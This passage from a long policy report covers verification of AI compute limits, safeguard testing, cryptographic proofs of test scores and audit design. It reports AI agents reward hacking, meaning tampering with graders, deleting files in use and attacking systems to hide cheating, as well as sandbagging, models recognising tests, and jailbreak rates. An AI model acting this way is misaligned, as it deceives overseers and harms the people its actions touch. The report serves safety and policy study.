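| Independent, and one alarm is enough | 47% | 6% | Yes |
| Independent, but only two of them cover the breach the state chooses | 19% | 6% | No |
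| Independent, and two alarms must agree | 11% | 0.1% | No |
| All miss the same breaches for the same reason | 10% | 1–6% | No |

The 47 per cent is 1 − 0.9^6, which assumes that a breach that escapes one check is no more likely to escape the next. Baker and colleagues describe their six approaches as largely independent, with some grounds. For example, a state that tampers with chips needs people to do it, and any of them might talk. But some problems would weaken several checks at once. A small, loyal team makes whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence less effective, and a flaw in a widely used security component could affect several devices. Nobody has measured how strongly the failures are linked, so the number of approaches is a poor guide to how likely they are, together, to catch a breach.

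Even with a false-alarm rate of 6 per cent, about 70 per cent of alarms will concern honest states if one state in 20 cheats during a given period. Waiting for two alarms before acting removes nearly all of these errors but misses most cheats. It makes more sense to treat a single alarm as grounds for a closer look than for punishment. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation or a temporary pause of the computers concerned.

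### Opponents with billions to spend

Scher and Thiergart assume an especially capable opponent, a state that has physical access to the chips and spends billions of dollars on AI, and potentially billions more on evading inspection. They want checks that make cheating several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. Baker and colleagues also address states determined to hide a breach, but put more weight on protecting secrets and having several approaches in reserve.

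Scher and Thiergart instead stress that giving inspectors access can often replace new technology. Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras without waiting for an invention. States could also physically limit what the chips can do together, for example by giving groups of 128 chips fast links within the group but slow links to the outside. The outside links would be fast enough to send out a chatbot's answers but too slow for the data that chips must exchange in a large, shared training run. The drawback of this access is that foreign inspectors would go inside some of the most sensitive buildings in the country.

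Neither study provides evidence that a state would agree to this. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will worldwide, comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Baker and colleagues base their conclusion on published research and 18 interviews with experts. They could outline a plausible answer to every method of evasion they identified, but a hostile state would look for methods they had missed. They recommend having skilled attackers try to break the devices before states depend on them.

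Progress since then has been uneven. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought secure location checks built into chips were at least two years away, and that most of the methods they described needed years of research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by feasibility and finds that the more practical ones mostly help with monitoring and administration. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, including meters on chips and proofs of how a developer trained a model, were still in research and development in April.

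### Finding out where chips are

The most practical work of 2026 concerns location, because the United States wants to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. The basic method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. The chip signs its reply with its secret key. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so each 100 km between the server and the chip adds a millisecond to the round trip, and a quick reply shows that the chip is near.

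*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100 and that Nvidia is developing its own. It estimates the cost at under $1 million for the chip's software and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the servers. It rates the method's effectiveness as high, although the method gives no information about a chip in a warehouse, and someone who controls a server can fake the measurements. If Congressman Bill Foster's account is right, Nvidia has been more guarded in public than in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Foster said that company representatives had told him they could implement the tracking in the Chip Security Act, a bill he supports. A trade group that includes Nvidia had called the bill's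 requirements "potentially infeasible".

Honest replies are often slow because internet traffic takes indirect routes and waits in queues. The inspector therefore has to allow extra time, which a smuggler with a direct fibre line can use to reply from farther away. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, propose reducing this extra time by putting a 5G radio in the same package as the chip. In their simulations, the inspector could reject every reply relayed from 300 km away with a fast type of 5G connection, compared with 2,000 km for ordinary 5G. Nobody has built the device, and the simulations left out some of its parts, including the check that the chip is connected to the right radio mast.

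The design also shows how false alarms mount up when a check runs continuously. An honest chip replies too slowly about once in 1,000 times. If a single slow reply permanently disabled a chip, about 63 per cent of honest chips would be disabled after 1,000 checks. Rajaraman and colleagues instead pause the chip until its next good reply, and flag it only after nine misses in 1,000. They calculate a false alarm rate of about one in a million for each run of 1,000 checks. This assumes that the misses are independent, but a faulty mast could cause many at once.

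These systems are better suited to catching smugglers than to catching governments that break a treaty. *5G CATS* relies on a licensed phone company, independent of the chip's owner, to run the radio mast. In a treaty between rivals, the inspected state would have authority over that company. Even a perfect location check also wouldn't show what the chip is computing.

Inspectors who visit in person can also be deceived. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the smugglers showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial numbers in place of servers already shipped to China, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors can counter this by switching machines on and using each chip's key to verify its identity. They can also demand that the owner deliver a randomly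 chosen chip to a nearby US embassy within 48 hours.

The Chip Security Act would leave much of this choice to the Commerce Department. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a post by a self-described non-expert, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. It gives the department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips, and accepts "periodic" on-site audits as one option. Rehman objects that these visits could be announced in advance, which would give a smuggler time to prepare. Congress had not passed the bill by early December, but *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leaders had cleared three chip export measures, apparently including this one, to join the annual defence bill.

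### Hidden data centres and more efficient training

Undeclared chips are probably the weakest point of any such agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that the search for hidden computers will be the first part to fail as dangerous models come to need less computing power. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment is large enough to identify in satellite images. In one test, a program that classified such images recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

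Sales records help narrow the search. Of an estimated 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder and leave about a million unaccounted for, which would still be enough for many hidden sites. If a state actively conceals its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be difficult to achieve. Their figure for what satellites can detect comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

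More efficient training makes verification harder. If better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability to a tenth, 1,000 H100s could do in 290 days what used to take 10,000 H100s the same time. The limit in the agreement would have to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 operations to cover the same ability, and inspectors would have to find sites too small to stand out in satellite images. Developers are also learning to train one model across several distant sites, so a state could divide a large project among buildings that each look ordinary.

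For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, and a register that starts there works the same way whether the chips end up in one large site or fifty small ones. The register does not cover the millions of chips already sold, and both studies leave open how far ordinary consumer chips could eventually replace the advanced ones. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could keep a fixed level of AI ability out of reach indefinitely. They think verification would let governments watch the most advanced models and prepare defences before the same abilities became cheap enough for many others to copy.

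## Controlled tests: how well safeguards hold and how well they can be checked

Counting chips can show how much computing power a developer used, but testers have to attack the finished model and its safeguards to find out whether it will help someone make a weapon. Governments and companies have run many such tests since 2023, though each result applies only to the set-up tested.

### What each safeguard lets a developer claim

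Some safeguards are meant for users who ask for something harmful, and others for AI agents that do something nobody asked for. Developers usually combine several, and each supports a different claim that an outsider could check.

| Safeguard | How it works | Claim an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The developer trains the model to turn down harmful requests | The model refuses a stated share of a stated set of requests |
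| Filters | A separate program reads requests and answers and blocks harmful ones | The filter stops a stated share of attacks and lets a stated share of harmless requests through |
| Account checks | The company verifies who its users are and bans those who misuse the model | A tester who behaves like an attacker loses access within a stated time |
| Staged access | The company gives the model to selected users first | Nobody outside the list can reach the model |
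| Permissions | The agent can use only the tools, files and accounts that someone has granted it | An agent instructed to exceed its permissions fails |
| Isolation | The agent runs on computers with no route to the outside | No traffic leaves the test network |
| Monitoring | A person or program watches the agent and can stop it | The monitor catches a stated share of planted violations within a stated time |

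Isolation and permissions are the easiest safeguards to check because engineers can inspect the ordinary computers and networks involved. Claims about refusals, filters and monitors are statistical, so a result depends heavily on how good the tester's sample of attacks is.

### Attacks on safeguards against misuse

A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across a range of such requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. The institute's staff pose as attackers, often working with the developer, and record how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. They have found one for every system whose safeguards they tested. Under these attacks, the models answered about as accurately as similar models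 with no safeguards.

The effort needed to bypass safeguards has risen in at least one area. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological weapons and similar misuse. An expert bypassed the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Bypassing the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours and a new attack, about 40 times as much effort. A novice would presumably need far longer.

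This comparison covers two systems in one of the most heavily defended areas, so it is weak evidence of a general trend. The institute found that basic, widely available attacks worked on some other recent systems, and that a system with strong defences in biology was often much easier to attack on other subjects. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a science test accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. If that is right, a legal requirement could improve safeguards substantially, because companies with weaker defences could do what those with stronger ones already do.

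More recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026. It gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For requests about chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it was 2.9 and 6.2 per cent.

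An attacker can try repeatedly, so even these low rates may allow a success. If each attempt had an independent 1.4 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 1 − 0.986^50, or about 51 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, so the chance could be lower if the attacker repeats a failed idea, or higher if they learn from each failure. Account checks are also supposed to catch a run of 50 suspicious requests, so a test of the model alone may understate the protection of the whole service.

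Results also depend heavily on the attacker's skill. Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people attack models for prizes. In the contest of 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, of which 157,308 (2.8 per cent) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3 per cent for the hardest model to 11.4 per cent for the easiest. Only about a quarter of the entrants (1,179) had any success, and they averaged 133 successes each. The average over all entrants is therefore a poor measure of what a skilled attacker could do.

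### How often agents cheat

Tests of agents measure what a model does when nobody is trying to misuse it. One common failure is reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check on a task without doing the task properly, for example by tampering with the scoring program or crossing a boundary it was supposed to respect. Measuring this is useful because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were trying to do well on a test.

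Gray Swan's test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and the company repeated each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. The company tested 20 models:

| Model or group | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
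| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom models is much too large to be due to chance, but the order near the top is uncertain. If each scenario had only one variant, each model had 125 runs, and 0.8 per cent would be a single run. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The developer's name also doesn't reliably predict a model's score, since Google had models at both 8.0 and 62.8 per cent. A good score on cheating does not imply a good score on other tests. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting hidden instructions in the material an agent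 reads. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private ones to developers.

Other studies suggest that cheating is common in cybersecurity tests. The UK AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to review the records of five frontier models. All five cheated, and when they were asked afterwards, their answers described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute treats the measured cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed cases.

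Telling an agent not to cheat reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 records individually. Under the ordinary instructions, 37.1 per cent of passes involved cheating. Stricter instructions, including a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, lowered the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Even under the strictest version, eight models obtained passes by cheating, and the instructions increased cheating in four models. Cheating also distorts measurements of danger. The average pass rate was 41.5 per cent, but 26.1 per cent without the cheated passes, so a government relying on the raw figure would have overestimated the models' hacking ability by more than half.

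Most of these tests examine one agent at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94 per cent of those that saw an accepted cheat cheated themselves. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 per cent of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. An agent that rarely cheats when tested alone may therefore cheat more often in a team, and a monitor that catches a cheat should probably also hide it from the other agents.

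### Signed test results from secure hardware

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train models on them, and most leading developers keep their models' parameters private. An outsider who reads that a model passed a test therefore has to trust the tester about the questions and the developer about which model it supplied. There are two ways to reduce the need for that trust.

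One is Confidential Computing, which runs the test in a secure enclave, a part of a computer that even its owner cannot read. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working version. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test questions and the program that will mark the answers.
2. The enclave starts from published software. The hardware signs a statement of which software is running and supplies a fresh encryption key.
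3. The developer and the auditor each check the signature. The developer then encrypts the model with the key and sends it in, and the auditor does the same with the test.
4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and produces a single score.
5. The enclave computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the model and another of the test. It signs a statement that the model with the first fingerprint got this score on the test with the second, and publishes the statement in a public log.
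6. When the model later goes into service in an enclave, the enclave compares its fingerprint with the one in the log. It can then sign each answer as coming from the tested model.

The test hides the questions from the developer and the model's parameters from the auditor. Without step 6, a developer could submit a cautious model for testing and sell a different one.

Schnabl and colleagues ran three standard tests of 500 questions each on a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The enclave processed 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary AI chip. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the AI chip's $0.12. Most of the difference came from using a general-purpose processor, which costs about 22 times as much as the AI chip for this work. The enclave roughly doubled that. They expect that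 AI chips with built-in enclaves could reduce the total to about five times the cost of the ordinary chip.

A stolen key would allow forgeries, as with chips that sign records of their work. The parties could make forgery harder by repeating the test on enclaves from several manufacturers, but this would also give a thief more chances, because breaking any one enclave would be enough to leak the model and the test.

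### Zero-knowledge proofs of a test score

The other method relies on mathematics rather than trust in hardware. A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker confirm that someone did a calculation correctly without seeing the secret numbers used in it.

A checker can verify a calculation without repeating it, as a simple example shows. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that table *A* times table *B* equals table *C*. The checker picks a random list of numbers *r*, multiplies *B* by *r* and then *A* by the result, and compares this with *C* times *r*. If *C* is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, multiplying *A* by *B* in the standard way takes a trillion multiplications, while the check takes 300 million. Modern proof systems apply related ideas to the whole calculation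 and add cryptography so that the checker doesn't need to see the tables.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed packaging such proofs into a verifiable test score for a model with private parameters. To keep the test private as well, the steps could be:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the model, a short code that fixes its parameters without revealing them.
2. The tester publishes a commitment to the questions and the marking rule, and then gives them to the developer in confidence.
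3. The developer runs the model and produces a proof that the committed model gives these answers to the committed questions.
4. The developer adds a proof that the answers earn the stated score under the marking rule.
5. Anyone can check the proofs against the two commitments, and learns only the score.

Unlike the enclave, this method reveals the questions to the developer, who needs them to run the calculation, though it still hides them from the public. The order of the first two steps prevents the developer from adjusting the model to fit the test. But the developer could still train its next model on the questions, so the tester would need new ones each time.

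Until recently, proofs of inference took too much computation to be practical for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a much larger system, FlashProve, in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), and suggested that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system that can prove longer answers but does not hide the model, and compares it with FlashProve. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) aims to produce proofs for commercial services without changing how they run the model.

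| System | Largest model in the main tests | Measured cost | Hides the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | 8 billion parameters | About 48 times the price of ordinary use | Yes, if the hardware is sound |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | 70–95 times the computing of ordinary use | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 41–50 times the time of ordinary use | No |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion for a full proof | 450 seconds per proof | Yes |

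The range for FlashProve comes from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). The model was Llama 4 Maverick, which uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. By default, the system proves one token of output after a text of 1,024 tokens. This takes 58.8 seconds on one H100 chip, according to *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method. Solberg's figures imply about nine seconds per proof in batches of 24. Proving a single token suits multiple-choice tests, where the answer is one letter. At the batched rate, one chip would take about two and a half hours to prove the answers to a thousand questions.

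An overhead of 50 or 90 times is too high for a commercial service to prove every answer, but acceptable for a test that a developer runs once before release. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token exchange at 6.4 cents, so proving a test of 1,000 such exchanges would cost $64. The best closed models are probably larger, so proving their exchanges would cost more, though still very little compared with training the models.

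Other problems are harder to solve. Proof systems work with whole numbers, while models normally use rounded decimals whose last digits vary from machine to machine. The developer therefore has to convert the model first, and the proof applies to the converted model, which is slightly different. Sable's converted version of its main test model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. Sable's longest proof covered 16,384 tokens, while an agent may work for hours and produce far more. An agent's test also depends on the computers it acts on, but the proof covers only the model. It also leaves out filters and account checks, which a developer would have to prove separately.

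### Models that recognise a test

A model's test score can be signed or backed by a valid zero-knowledge proof and still be misleading if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute notes evidence that models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use. A model might behave better in a test of its conduct, or deliberately do badly in a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

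In experiments, models told to sandbag could do so subtly enough to fool automated monitors. There is much weaker evidence that models sandbag without being told to. The institute searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found no model that wrote in its reasoning that it intended to underperform, although in a few cases a model noticed the test and acted differently. The search could not detect a model that sandbagged without writing about it. The records also date from 2025 or earlier, and when the institute replayed its July 2026 incident, newer Claude models stated more often that they were being tested.

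One way to detect sandbagging, where a model fails on purpose, is to train a probe, a small program that looks for signs of it in the model's internal activity. In the institute's experiments, probes worked well on small models, even on difficult tasks where monitors that read only the output did worse. Both methods became less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task. Detection is difficult partly because a deliberate failure can look like an unintended one.

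Another approach is to make the test look like ordinary work. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into realistic programming tasks so that a program can reliably detect whether an agent has taken one. The main purpose is to avoid relying on human or AI judges, but a test inside an ordinary task should also be harder to recognise. A capable model may still notice that the shortcut is suspiciously convenient.

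The most promising response may be to inspect real use at random, so that the model has no separate test to recognise. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) uses an economic model to show that rare checks can deter if the penalty is large enough, as with inspections of states. A developer can set an agent's penalty in training as high as it likes, whereas a human employee can't lose more than they own. But rare checks are enough only if the agent can neither predict them nor destroy the evidence.

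Gans and Holden apply this to the Hugging Face intrusion. Many of the agents already had the answers to their test, but they expected a check on how they had obtained them and kept attacking other systems to defeat that check. OpenAI's grader made no such check, but expecting one changed the agents' behaviour, largely by giving them a reason to hide what they had done.

Secure hardware could help with the evidence, since an enclave that signs every answer produces a record that would be hard for an agent to alter. Random checks would then work fairly well against frequent, minor misconduct. They are much less useful against a model that behaves well thousands of times and then does something catastrophic once, because inspectors would find out too late.

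### Open-weight models

Whoever downloads an open-weight model controls every safeguard that came with it. The UK AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques cheaply remove trained refusals, and that users can simply switch off filters that run alongside the model. The developer cannot fix newly discovered weaknesses in copies already in circulation. The institute's experts broke the safeguards of open-weight models much faster than those of well-defended closed models, although some closed models were about as easy to break.

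One proposed remedy is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has no harmful knowledge for users to extract. The institute describes early evidence that this can work without damaging useful abilities, but it is unclear how precisely developers can target the knowledge they want to exclude. The method also seems better suited to biology, where some dangerous facts are specialised, than to hacking, which mostly relies on an ordinary understanding of software.

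A tester can also remove the safeguards before the developer publishes the model, and then measure what the model can do. This shows the risk more accurately than testing refusals that will not last. The developer can publish the model with some confidence if the stripped version adds little to what people can already do. If it adds a lot, withholding the model is the only dependable safeguard.

Others accept that dangerous abilities will eventually spread and try to gain time. In late 2025, open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, according to data the institute cites. Strong safeguards on the leading models could give defenders that long to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws the models can find. The safeguards could not give this preparation time to a country whose institutions had no access to those models in the meantime.

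Proofs are easiest to use with open-weight models, which have the weakest safeguards. The parameters of these models are public, so anyone can compute their fingerprints, and the proof has no secret to protect. A hospital could use Sable to confirm that its supplier runs the original model rather than a copy without refusals. This would protect the hospital from a careless supplier, but it would not stop a criminal who alters a private copy and has no reason to provide a proof.

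### Why passing is weaker evidence than failing

A successful attack proves that the tested version of a safeguard failed, while failed attacks can only show that the success rate is probably below some limit. If testers make 1,000 independent attempts and none succeeds, they can be 95 per cent confident that the success rate for attempts of that kind is below about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a million such attempts would still produce about 3,000 successes.

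The calculation also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval [test] behind it". The better defended of the two systems that the UK AI Security Institute compared fell to a new attack that took an expert seven hours to develop. A test made up of known attacks would have missed it.

A certificate based on such tests should therefore state how much effort the safeguard withstood. For instance, it could record that four experts who knew how the filters worked each spent 40 hours attacking a named version in November 2026 and found no universal jailbreak. A foreign regulator could compare that with the effort it expects from real attackers, and could ask for a new test whenever the developer changes the model or someone publishes a new kind of attack.

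## Field experiments and audit designs: who should check the developers

Auditors who certify safety may have reasons to be lenient, because in most industries the company being audited chooses and pays them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised experiment on whether this arrangement distorts audit results and whether another works better. The auditors measured factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

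### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit. The state's High Court introduced the requirement because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each factory hired a private firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year and measure air and water pollution. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, when a proper one would have cost a typical textile plant about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

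The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. A control group of 240 plants went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers and the state pollution regulator made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
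4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also made unannounced visits to a sample of control plants, whose auditors did not know that anyone might repeat their readings. For particulates, a common air pollutant, auditors in this group had reported 7 per cent of plants as over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59 per cent over it. Of the auditors' readings, 73 per cent were just under the limit (between 75 and 100 per cent of it), compared with 19 per cent of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

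The reform reduced these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at the plants where the central fund paid them. More honest firms joining the scheme therefore cannot explain the improvement.

Pollution also fell, though less evenly. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants with reformed audits was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the control group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because more honest reports changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit,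 but in less than 10 per cent where it was up to one and a half times the limit. The size of the effect also depends on a few very dirty control plants. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but no group that year had the other three changes without the bonus. The study lasted only two years, and auditors and back-checkers might have begun to collude if it had continued.

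### Copying the reform for AI

AI testers have a similar conflict of interest. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that philanthropy and developers pay for most outside assessments, and that testers and developers usually negotiate the terms in private. Testers also need the developer's goodwill to get access to its next model. If a central fund paid the testers, the developer would no longer control their fees but would still control their access. Reforming AI auditing would therefore also require giving auditors a legal right to examine the models.

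Back-checks would need adjusting because there are so few developers. If six developers each had one audit a year, and each audit had a 20 per cent chance of being back-checked, there would be no back-check in about a quarter of years (0.8^6 is 0.26). It would be better for a second team to repeat a random fifth of the tests in every audit. Assigning auditors at random is also harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on frontier safety evaluation, most of them in a handful of specialised organisations. A regulator would have to choose at random from the few teams qualified for each subject.

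The accuracy bonus is the hardest part to apply to AI. Two honest teams that sample the same chimney should get roughly the same reading, but attacking a model takes skill and luck, so their results may differ. A bonus for agreeing with the second team would also penalise an auditor who found a flaw that team had missed. It would make more sense to reward auditors for failures that another team can reproduce from their instructions.

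### What a frontier AI audit would examine

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft or tampering, and social harms such as addiction or encouragement of self-harm. Auditors would check whether a company's claims are true and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Many contributors work for organisations that test AI and would gain business from the proposal, but Brundage and colleagues openly acknowledge what the cheaper audits would miss.

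The main unit of examination is the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. An audit of a single product can be accurate and still give a misleading picture of the company. An audit of OpenAI's public models, for example, would not have covered the internal agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal. A company might also protect its public service well but store the model's parameters carelessly. A thief who copied them could run the model without the filters the auditor had tested.

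Auditors would need confidential material for this, such as training records, logs of computing use, notes of safety decisions and interviews with staff. To protect trade secrets, they could work on the company's premises or on monitored computers, and limit the most sensitive files to part of the team. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do.

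The proposal has four assurance levels, which indicate how far readers can rely on the result. The costs are rough estimates, and the dates are forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What it can detect | What it cannot rule out | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment; practice that differs from the documents | Already |
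| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Several systems, logs, safety documents, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good test results | Hidden training runs; problems in areas the auditor did not sample | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and records, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undeclared training runs | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
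| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | As level 3, plus signed hardware records and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Both levels assume the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. Such audits may be acceptable to a customer or an insurer, but they are much less useful to a government that suspects a foreign developer of lying. That government would want level 4, which depends partly on unfinished hardware checks.

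Results at any level can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models and filters. Under the proposal, a certificate would lapse automatically after an important change, but the industry has not agreed on which changes count as important.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the White House announced the voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, along with an executive order. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, but later reports list SpaceX in place of xAI. The four commitments are technical controls, internal monitoring, independent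 audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal, 2026, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*).

The accord had no deadlines at first. A White House task force adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported, and in early December it agreed dates with the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

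- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Each company will hire its own auditor, the arrangement that produced the false reports in Gujarat. The December deadline is for hiring the auditor, and Stan notes that there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The published commitments also set no level of assurance, so a company could meet the deadline by ordering a three-week test of one product or by starting a years-long examination of the whole business. The companies had about four weeks' notice, which is little time to negotiate deeper access.

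The accord is fast, since no bill in Congress could have produced an audit by January. The companies may also choose auditors with reputations to protect. Duflo and colleagues think reputation works better in markets with a few large audit firms, but add that recent American experience suggests it is not enough without a regulator.

A body between the developers and their auditors could reduce the conflict of interest. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026), modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees US securities brokers. If the new authority assigned auditors and paid them from a common levy, it would copy two of the four changes in Gujarat. But the developers would still fund the authority and might control it. Brundage and colleagues want a private non-profit to oversee AI auditors, with government-approved standards and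 significant board representation from outside the AI and auditing industries.

### Three proposals in Congress

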